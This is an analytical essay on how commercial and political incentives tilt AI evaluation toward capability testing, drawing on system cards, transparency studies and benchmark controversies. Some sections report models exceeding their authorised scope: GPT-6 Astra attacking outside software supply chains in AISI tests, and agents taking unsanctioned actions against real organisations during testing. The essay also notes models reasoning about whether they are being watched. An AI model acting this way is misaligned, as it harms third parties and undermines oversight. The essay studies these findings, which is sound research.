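# Commercial and political incentives that tilt AI evaluation toward capability testing

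## Three kinds of AI evaluation and two explanations for their balance

AI evaluation is the testing and measurement of AI systems, above all the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Some evaluations measure what a system can do. Others measure what it tends to do when people use it, and a smaller number measure how its wide use affects people and institutions. Developers and governments put most of their visible effort into the first kind. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper that proposes a formal measure of behavioural tendencies, begins by observing that evaluators have mostly measured capabilities.

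There are two competing explanations for that imbalance. Companies and governments may favor capability testing because it is profitable or politically safe, or because they have concluded that it reduces risk most.

### One model, three questions

GPT-6 Astra, a language model OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because several groups have studied its effect on computer security.

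A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when testers help it perform at its best. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well Astra can write working exploits, meaning code that turns a software flaw into control over a machine. The test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and earns credit for each stage it reaches, up to running code of its own choosing. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled from its training. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that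 set, Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set models the harder task of taking over a simulated company network with no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No security staff were watching the network, model safeguards were off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test therefore shows that a model can take over such a network under laboratory conditions that favour the attacker.

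A *propensity evaluation* tests how a model tends to behave, including how often it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of models in simulated security challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The instructions named certain subnetworks as in scope. AISI counted how often a model instead went after an outside open-source project to get malicious code into software that the target used. Astra tried to deliver such code in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI also added a line to the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour, stating that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra's attacks on outside targets then fell from 26 of 50 runs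 to 4 of 49.

OpenAI's own test of much the same tendency gave the opposite result, making the newer model look much better than its predecessor rather than worse. Its researchers took very hard exploitation tasks and planted an easier, unauthorised target in the surrounding test software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did.

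Both results can be right, because the two tests gave Astra different incentives. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, which engineers measure by finding the force at which the glass breaks. The tester wants to estimate *p(v | π, θ)*, the probability of a behaviour *v* given features of the situation *π* and fixed properties of the system *θ*. To measure a capability, the tester varies the demands of the task, such as the number of steps in an attack; to measure a propensity, the tester varies the incentives, such as whether the instructions make the act look justified or whether anyone seems to be watching. A single percentage describes the system's behaviour at only one setting of *π*. The results are also harder to interpret because Astra often reasoned about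 whether its surroundings were real, which AISI thinks may have driven some of the attacks it recorded.

A *societal impact evaluation* measures effects on people and institutions, such as bias, mental health, jobs or energy use. A security version would measure whether Astra's release has changed the number of attacks, but the evidence on this is poor. Google's threat researchers counted 141 software flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But that count ended just before Astra came out. ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* covers a later Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which found breaches up 30% to 100% on the year. Two large firms, Sophos and Huntress, saw no rise in incidents, and a third firm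 said its increase had built up over the whole year. None of these figures separates Astra's effect from that of other models, or from that of a run of serious software flaws that surfaced the same autumn.

A better design needs a comparison group. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used one to study a different model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which a small group of large US technology firms received early. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, while the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. Mosk also found that outside researchers, who earn bounties for reporting bugs, reported about half as many in the code of firms with early access and more in other firms' code, a shift that testing the model alone could not have revealed.

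### How testing feeds into decisions, and who does it

*Elicitation*, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, can decide the result of a test. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how, with a warning line at 80%, the experts' consensus score. Astra scored 63% but refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. For some other biology tests, the company used a version of the model trained not to refuse. Even so, OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, since better tools or longer runs might bring out more.

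Elicitation is less suited to measuring propensity. A tester who pushes hard enough will get bad behaviour from most systems, and Voudouris and colleagues complain that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) cannot show whether a failure would occur regularly or only under contrived provocation.

The developer publishes its results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. Astra's card covers more than capabilities, including deception, obedience to restrictions, conversations about self-harm and protections for teenagers. The *safety framework*, the developer's written policy that ties safeguards to thresholds, has more influence on what happens after a test. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches its top cybersecurity level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended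 systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. Both conditions describe what the model can do and leave out how often it would do so unasked. A capability result can therefore trigger obligations in a way that most propensity results cannot. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, observe that release decisions increasingly rest on cyber capability benchmarks.

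Four sorts of evaluator appear in the record on Astra. OpenAI did most of the testing itself, which makes it first-party evaluation. Everyone else counts as a third party:

- State institutes. AISI tested Astra before release, with access to its raw reasoning.
- Contractors and partner organisations. Irregular tested hacking, SecureBio biology and Apollo Research deception. Apollo's window was three days, and it saw the model's reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.
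- Academics, who often have no early access and work from released models or public data, as Mosk did with vulnerability records.

Access affects the balance because outsiders cannot measure everything that a developer can. Misuse is the clearest case. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and only the company that runs the service holds such records in full.

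### The two explanations and what they predict

The *evaluation portfolio* is the division of effort, money and publication among the three kinds of evaluation. According to the *pressure explanation*, the portfolio reflects what is profitable or politically safe to measure. A high capability score helps a company sell its product and helps a government show that it takes national security seriously. A finding that the product deceives its users or makes some of them ill does not help sales and may be used in a lawsuit. According to the *priority explanation*, the portfolio reflects a reasoned judgement about which measurements reduce risk most. The simplest version is that a model that cannot do grave harm need not be tested for its tendency to do it.

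Each explanation has observable consequences. If pressure is at work, we would expect developers to report less where bad results would hurt them, even though measurement remains feasible. Feasibility matters because gaps can also arise when something is difficult to measure. Voudouris and colleagues point out that benchmarks dominate capability testing partly because they are simple and cheap and produce one number that seems comparable across systems. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working document from early 2024, adds that success at a task is easy to define, whereas distinguishing honest from dishonest behaviour takes judgement. There is therefore stronger evidence of pressure when a developer stops reporting a working measure than when it never measured something hard. If pressure is at work, we would also expect the scope of testing to change when a new government or market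 arrives, even without new evidence.

The priority explanation predicts a written rationale, changes that follow evidence, and a similar balance among evaluators with nothing to sell. A rationale is easy to write afterwards, so it carries the most weight when it was written before the choice and ruled out some options. I think the comparison with evaluators who have nothing to sell is stronger evidence, but it is imperfect because academics may favour capability benchmarks that are cheap to run, and a state institute answers to ministers.

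When an organisation changes its testing after new evidence, its motive can be hard to infer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role as evaluating the capabilities of frontier models. During routine capability testing in July 2026, models under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) puts the number of actions at 19. By the end of September AISI had built and published the propensity test described above, modelled on such cases. OpenAI likewise designed its planted-target test after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that same month. The priority explanation predicts that organisations will change their tests in response to new evidence, as both did here. But this evidence was also publicly embarrassing, and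 an organisation that cared only about its reputation might have done the same. Cases with new evidence but no publicity, or publicity but no new evidence, are more useful for distinguishing the two explanations.

### An invented payoff example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the pressure explanation can work without anyone acting in bad faith. A firm is deciding which tests to run on a new model, and good and bad results are equally likely. A strong capability result is worth 10 in sales and attention. If the result is weak, the firm leaves it unpublished and loses nothing. A clean propensity result is worth 2 in reassurance. A bad one later becomes public through a leak or a lawsuit, and the firm loses 3.

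| Choice | Good result | Bad result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the capability test | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Run the propensity test | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Skip the propensity test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip it, with a penalty of 5 for not testing | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A firm that looks only at its own payoff runs the capability test and skips the propensity test. A penalty of 5 for not testing reverses the second choice, because running the propensity test loses only 0.5 on average. Any penalty above 0.5 would have the same effect.

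The propensity test breaks even when the chance of a clean result is 60%, because 0.6 × 2 equals 0.4 × 3. Only firms that expect a clean result will test, so the published results will make models look better than they are. If a firm could hide a bad result permanently, the test would be worth 1 on average and the firm would run it in private. The risk of exposure deters the firm from testing, so a law that forced firms to publish whatever they found, without requiring them to test, could reduce the amount of testing.

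The example leaves out the value of finding a fault before customers do. If that is worth more than 0.5 on average, a selfish firm will test even without a penalty. The example also ignores that a finding of strong capability can have drawbacks for the firm. The Critical rating, for instance, committed OpenAI to expensive safeguards.

### Running, publishing and acting

Arguments about the portfolio often confuse running a test, publishing the results and acting on them. Outsiders mostly see published results. A missing result may mean that nobody ran the test, or that somebody ran it but didn't publish the result, and these problems need different remedies.

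Developers can also have good reasons to withhold information. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets in an internal test of escaping software sandboxes, but it withheld the names of the affected software because the makers had not yet fixed the flaws. Six days after release, OpenAI also removed from the system card a plot comparing how often models reasoned about being graded or monitored. It said it wanted to reduce confusion, a reason that is harder for outsiders to assess.

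Acting on findings is a separate step. OpenAI's capability findings led it to encrypt copies of the model, isolate the model more strictly and widen monitoring. For propensity, it introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. By contrast, OpenAI released Astra on the same day that it summarised an early version of AISI's supply-chain findings in the system card, with 60 attacks in 499 runs. The release was not necessarily reckless, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI built to block such attacks and thought they would probably have stopped much of the behaviour. But the framework set no rate of unsanctioned attacks that would have required OpenAI to delay a release.

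## What published counts show about the balance

Researchers have counted AI evaluations by scoring the reports that accompany new models, classifying research papers and sorting benchmark questions. These counts measure different things, and none gives a simple ratio of capability to propensity testing. But they make it possible to check one prediction of the pressure explanation, that developers report less where bad results would hurt them.

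### What developers report when they release a model

The most detailed count, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), concerns societal impact. It covers 186 reports that developers published with new models, the latest from the third quarter of 2025, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came wholly from third parties and 17 from the models' own developers. In the other 20, a developer reported results for its own models and its rivals'.

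Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions. A report that leaves a topic out gets 0. A vague statement, such as a claim that the company checks for bias, gets 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method gets 2, and a result that readers can properly understand or reproduce gets 3. For environmental and financial costs, a developer gets 1 just for naming its hardware or the amount of computation it used. As a check, pairs of annotators independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

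The table shows the share of release reports that scored above zero on each dimension, and the number of results that outsiders published about particular models.

| Dimension | Release reports that cover it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
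| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

Only 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%) mention moderation labour, meaning the working conditions of the people who label training data and review harmful material. Outsiders cannot report on these conditions themselves, because the developer and its contractors hold the information about who did the work.

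First-party reports average 0.77 for detail and third-party evaluations average 2.64, but the way these averages are calculated favors third-party evaluations. The first-party average includes a zero for every dimension that a release report omits, while the third-party average covers only evaluations that exist. Excluding those zeros would raise the average for release reports to about 1.7, judging by the study's tables, and halve the gap. The researchers also included only peer-reviewed third-party papers, and reviewers tend to insist on a description of the method.

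A regression that adjusts for differences such as provider, country and year also shows developers scoring lower than third parties on six dimensions. The coefficients are log-odds and range from −2.22 for financial cost to −4.66 for unequal performance, which means a developer's odds of reaching any given score are about 9 to 106 times lower than a third party's. But the regression uses the same zeros, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from thin reports rather than missing ones.

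Comparing types of developer is more useful for judging motive. If commercial pressure keeps scores down, universities and non-profits that build models should score higher than companies. They do on environmental impact, where academic developers average 1.50, non-profits 1.33 and companies 0.59. On bias, however, companies average 0.76, non-profits 0.50 and academic developers 0.38. The non-commercial groups are small, with 8 academic and 12 non-profit releases, and one interviewee suggested that non-profits evaluate less because they have fewer resources. Still, the comparison supports the commercial pressure explanation for the environmental scores, though not for the bias scores.

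### The fall in environmental and bias reporting

Combining the study's quarterly averages by year, weighted by the number of models, shows how reporting changed.

| Year | Models | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

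Environmental reporting fell furthest. Some of that decline may come from the many new companies that entered the sample as it grew quickly. Comparing successive releases from one company avoids this problem. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues describe similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's decline cannot include environmental reporting, on which all nine of its releases scored zero.

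The decline in environmental reporting is the best evidence of pressure in the study, because developers stopped reporting impacts they had shown they could measure. Software tools already estimate emissions from hardware and running time. The researchers attribute the gaps on privacy and moderation labour, however, to a lack of reliable methods.

The environmental decline could have other causes, though. One interviewee pointed out that emissions depend on a data centre's location, which some cloud providers won't reveal. Developers also get credit for disclosing their hardware and computation, so a company could lose points by hiding those figures from competitors, even if it doesn't fear environmental criticism. That secrecy would still be a response to commercial pressure.

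Developers also publish some information late. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Large model appeared roughly six to eighteen months after release, and OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared after a year and a half. These later reports tended to be more thorough than those at launch. A low score at release can therefore reflect a delay rather than a refusal to publish, although many customers have already chosen a model by the time the figures come out.

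In the third quarter of 2025, the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and the average for sensitive content rose from 0.55 to 1.36, while the average for environmental cost fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so two or three careful developers could have caused the rebound.

### What people inside the companies said

The researchers also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation.

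A model designer at a US company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The designer added that bias gets reasonable attention but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate it is "something we downplay". An evaluation developer at a Canadian company called the environment a touchy subject and said companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing.

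This is unusually direct evidence of motive. The designer's first remark is about which tests a company runs, and the Canadian developer's is about which results it publishes, so pressure seems to affect both. The designer's remark about bias fits the study's own figures less well, because bias scores more than tripled at about the time the designer made it. The designer's employer may not have been among the developers whose reporting improved.

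Fear of embarrassment can also increase testing. Developers report on sensitive content more consistently than on any other topic, and the designer said companies evaluate it intensively. One of the academics said companies worry about toxic output because they already manage it as a reputational risk. The contrast with energy use makes sense given what outsiders can find out for themselves. Anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot's racist reply, so a company gains little by not testing for such replies. But a company can avoid scrutiny of its energy use by not reporting it, because outsiders cannot measure a data centre's electricity use themselves. Another interviewee gave the simpler reason that people know better how to measure sensitive content than the other topics.

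Several interviewees described obstacles unrelated to image. Good tests do not exist for many of the topics, new ones take a long time to design, and a non-profit employee said there weren't enough researchers to do the work. An evaluator at another US company said firms also test to understand their own risks and decide how much to accept. A company with that motive would run some unflattering tests even if it published none of the results.

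The interviews can't show how common any of these motives is. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts and those contacts' recommendations. The interview guide called for showing participants the graphs of reporting trends before asking for an explanation, and it gave legal risk and reputational harm as examples of barriers. This may have prompted people to talk about reputation. The Canadian developer was also describing companies in general rather than a decision at their own employer.

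### What the scores leave out

Reuel and colleagues scored how detailed a report was, not the effort or quality of the testing behind it. A badly designed bias test can therefore score a 3 if the report describes it well, and careful tests that a company keeps private get no points.

Their seven dimensions also exclude dangerous capabilities, deception and disobedience. The researchers looked at joint evaluations by bodies such as AISI, Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, but left them out because those evaluations deal with subjects such as biosecurity. A developer could therefore test its model extensively for deception and still score close to zero. The averages of 0.51 for Anthropic and 1.30 for Google don't show how the two companies divide their work between capability and propensity. The researchers also excluded effects on jobs, inequality and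 public trust, because these depend on how people use a model after release.

Reports also often lack detail on topics that are unlikely to embarrass a company. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, including well-known tests of mathematics and coding. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of those settings and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers could rarely check a score against another source. Developers evidently leave out methods even for scores they would like to advertise, so a lack of detail is weak evidence of concealment.

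Developers also generally score low on broader measures of openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades them on 100 indicators, which cover subjects such as training data as well as testing. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an average score of 37 in October 2023, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a rise to 58 in 2024 followed by a fall to 40. The set of companies changes between editions (10 in the first and 14 in the second), so some of the change in scores may come from the sample.

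The 2025 edition, which bears more directly on testing, found that companies usually disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but say little about their methods and involve few third parties. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, ranked in the middle. The index's creators suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from being highly transparent. If so, a public ranking may discourage very low disclosure but do little to encourage high disclosure.

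*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, audits the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators, but only for their coverage of this subject. Among the generators that had a model or system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. *Position* cautions that a company may have safeguards it doesn't document. Missing documentation is especially hard to interpret here because many countries forbid producing such material, which limits what a company can legally test.

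### What researchers study

Release documents show only part of a company's work, so it is useful to count research papers as well. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers came from five large developers and six US universities and were published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

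These subjects appear in 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones. After adjusting for shared authorship, the researchers counted 8 corporate and 53 academic papers on misinformation, a much wider gap than in the sample as a whole, where academics published 2.3 times as many papers. The researchers also counted 6 corporate and 16 academic papers on behavioural effects, which include flattery and persuasion. None of those dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots.

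Accuracy is the exception. Companies published 24 papers on problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, and universities published 28, but these papers made up twice as large a share of the companies' total. Customers notice and complain about these faults, so the pattern is consistent with a commercial motive, although the numbers are small and the search would miss papers that used different terms.

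The overall difference between companies and universities is only two percentage points. Commercial incentives alone can't easily explain this, because academics with nothing to sell also neglect these subjects. Another possible cause is that outsiders lack access to companies' usage records. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies keep those records private partly because the records could become evidence in lawsuits.

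They propose a second cause alongside commercial incentives: the view that the model itself is the main source of danger and that unlikely but catastrophic events should take priority. This is how critics would describe the priority explanation. The count cannot separate the two causes, since either would produce many papers about models in the laboratory and few about their effects on users. It also excludes system cards, so it omits much of the testing that companies do before a release.

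Evaluators were already neglecting effects on people in 2023. For *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by October 2023, and sorted them into tests of a system's capability, studies of people interacting with it, and studies of its impact on society or the environment. Most were capability tests. The researchers thought this was partly because developers' launch announcements concentrated on such tests. Coverage was uneven even for popular subjects, with 60 of the 83 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms looking only at text.

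### How labels change the count

In the 2023 survey, "capability" covers nearly any test of an AI system in isolation, including tests for bias and toxic language. Other researchers would classify those as tests of propensity or societal impact. The survey is therefore good evidence that few people were studying effects on users, but it cannot show that developers neglected their models' tendencies.

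Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) show in *Bench-2-CoP* how much the choice of categories can change the answer. They first listed 23 benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. Under the definitions used so far, 20 of these test general capability, in areas such as coding, mathematics and reading. One, SecureBio, is a dangerous-capability evaluation because it tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The other two are TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. All five companies used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but only two used TruthfulQA and only two used BBQ. The list is close to a direct count of first-party benchmarks, but it leaves out tests that companies build for themselves, which include much of the testing for deception and disobedience.

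The researchers then had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This time propensities dominated, with an average of 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions falling under the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% under lack of reliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

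The two results conflict because of what the second count included and how the researchers labelled it. They had removed the coding and mathematics benchmarks as having little to do with safety. More than half of the remaining questions came from MMLU, which most developers present as a test of knowledge. If a wrong answer to a history question counts as a hallucination, a history exam counts as a propensity evaluation. Someone could cite the second count to argue that the field neglects capabilities, or the list of 23 to argue the opposite.

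Choosing labels more carefully would not remove the difficulty, because the same score can reflect both what a model knows and how it tends to behave. For example, if a benchmark measures honesty by counting false answers, a model that has learned more facts will get a better honesty score even if it is just as willing to bluff when it doesn't know.

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks rose with the models' general capability and the computing power used to train them. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, the practice that gives the paper its title. A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures only capability, since developers may also train their stronger models more carefully.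 A benchmark with a low correlation may still be a bad one, because a test that produced random scores would also have a low correlation.

A tally based on labels therefore probably overstates the amount of separate safety testing, because some tests labeled as safety largely repeat capability tests. A capability test can also partly measure how a model tends to behave. GPT-6 Astra refused questions in OpenAI's biology test, so its capability score partly reflected its tendency to refuse. A sounder method would sort tests by whether the tester varied the task's difficulty or the model's incentives, following the distinction that Voudouris and colleagues draw. This requires a description of how each test worked, which developers often leave out.

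## Benchmark scores as advertising: Llama 4 and GPT-6 Astra

Most people who read a launch announcement compare the scores without asking how the developer ran each test, and capability benchmarks make that comparison easy. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. A table further down listed 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Customers can compare the two scores without knowing any mathematics.

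High scores help AI companies win customers and sometimes recruit engineers and researchers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. She adds that OpenAI would like investors to think it has the best models before a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that one leaderboard's scores had come to influence how people judged billions of dollars of investment.

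Propensity results are harder to use in advertising because developers rarely run the same tests. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes rival models' scores in all six rows of its coding table, but in only one of the six rows of its alignment table. OpenAI labels four of the six alignment tests "internal", so a competitor can't easily publish its own score. Even similar tests can rank two models in opposite orders, as AISI's and OpenAI's tests of unauthorised attacks did. Societal impact results usually arrive months after launch, if at all, and rarely isolate the effect of one company's product.

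Companies also advertise good propensity results. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and contrasted its clean record on the planted-target test with GPT-5.6 Sol's poor one. Sol's bad result became useful to OpenAI once the new model no longer had the problem. The test was new, so OpenAI could not have published that result when it released Sol.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

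Willison was referring to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the probability that voters prefer the first is 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)). A model with a 10-point lead therefore wins about 51% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

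The votes behind the scores reflect style as well as ability, though people often read the scores as a ranking of ability. A developer can raise a model's score by making the model more capable or by making its answers more pleasing.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. A different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had taken second place on the Arena, but the public could not download it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version to the ranking. It ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

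The fall looks worse than it was, because neighbouring models often differed only marginally. The Decoder also noted that the Arena placed the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The released model was not the one that had placed second, but it was respectable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 at the time of its release on an index that combines many benchmarks.

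Meta may not have broken any rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the submitted model's name included "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the result did not apply to the model people could download. Meta denied inflating its scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them.

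### Choosing the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the main Arena in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 16 more on its vision leaderboard. Google had 10 private versions on the main Arena between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test several versions at once and publish only the score of the one it preferred.

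This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that 27 versions have the same true score, *β*. Each measured score differs from *β* by a random error, because different people vote on different requests. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the highest score will on average be

*E*[highest score] = *β* + *m*·*σ*

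where *m* is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions *m* is 2.0, so the developer can expect to publish a score two standard deviations above the truth. The table shows the gain in Arena points for two plausible amounts of noise.

| Versions tested | *m* | Gain if *σ* = 5 | Gain if *σ* = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
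| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

The smaller *σ* comes from LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The larger *σ* comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 21 points, and four other models scored between them.

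LMArena replied that the two margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits ordinary noise when it publishes the best of many scores. LMArena's criticism of the paper's simulation was stronger, because the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance that the researchers had chosen. The paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in its summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

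LMArena made two further arguments for private testing. The first was that new votes after release soon offset a lucky score. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would eventually correct the ranking, but a launch gets most of its publicity in the first few days.

LMArena also argues that testing helps developers find their best model, which is what a benchmark should do. The versions do differ in practice, and two versions of a larger model that Singh and colleagues entered scored 1097 and 1059. If the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the highest scorer will appear about 32 points better than the average version. 90% of that lead will be real, but only in the sense that Arena voters prefer that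 version.

The main cause of Llama 4's thirty-place difference in rank must be that Meta ranked one version and released another. Luck alone can't explain it. In the two experiments, 17 points spanned four places in the ranking and 38 points spanned nine, so a gain of 10 or 20 points would not move a model thirty places.

The researchers also argued that large companies benefit from seeing more of the Arena's data. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain might not carry over to the Arena itself.

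Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and believed the Arena was showing its model too rarely. LMArena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could test models under it, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The researchers and LMArena therefore disagree about how widely developers knew about private testing, but LMArena did not challenge the count of 27 in its reply.

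### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test.

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The model can keep notes between moves, but it loses its private reasoning. The other harness uses the context management OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model does not lose track of earlier moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

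| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher with no reasoning effort on the second harness than with maximum effort on the first. ARC Prize put the best score from each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, in the first line of its summary. It recommended the standard harness for comparing companies' models. It also said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

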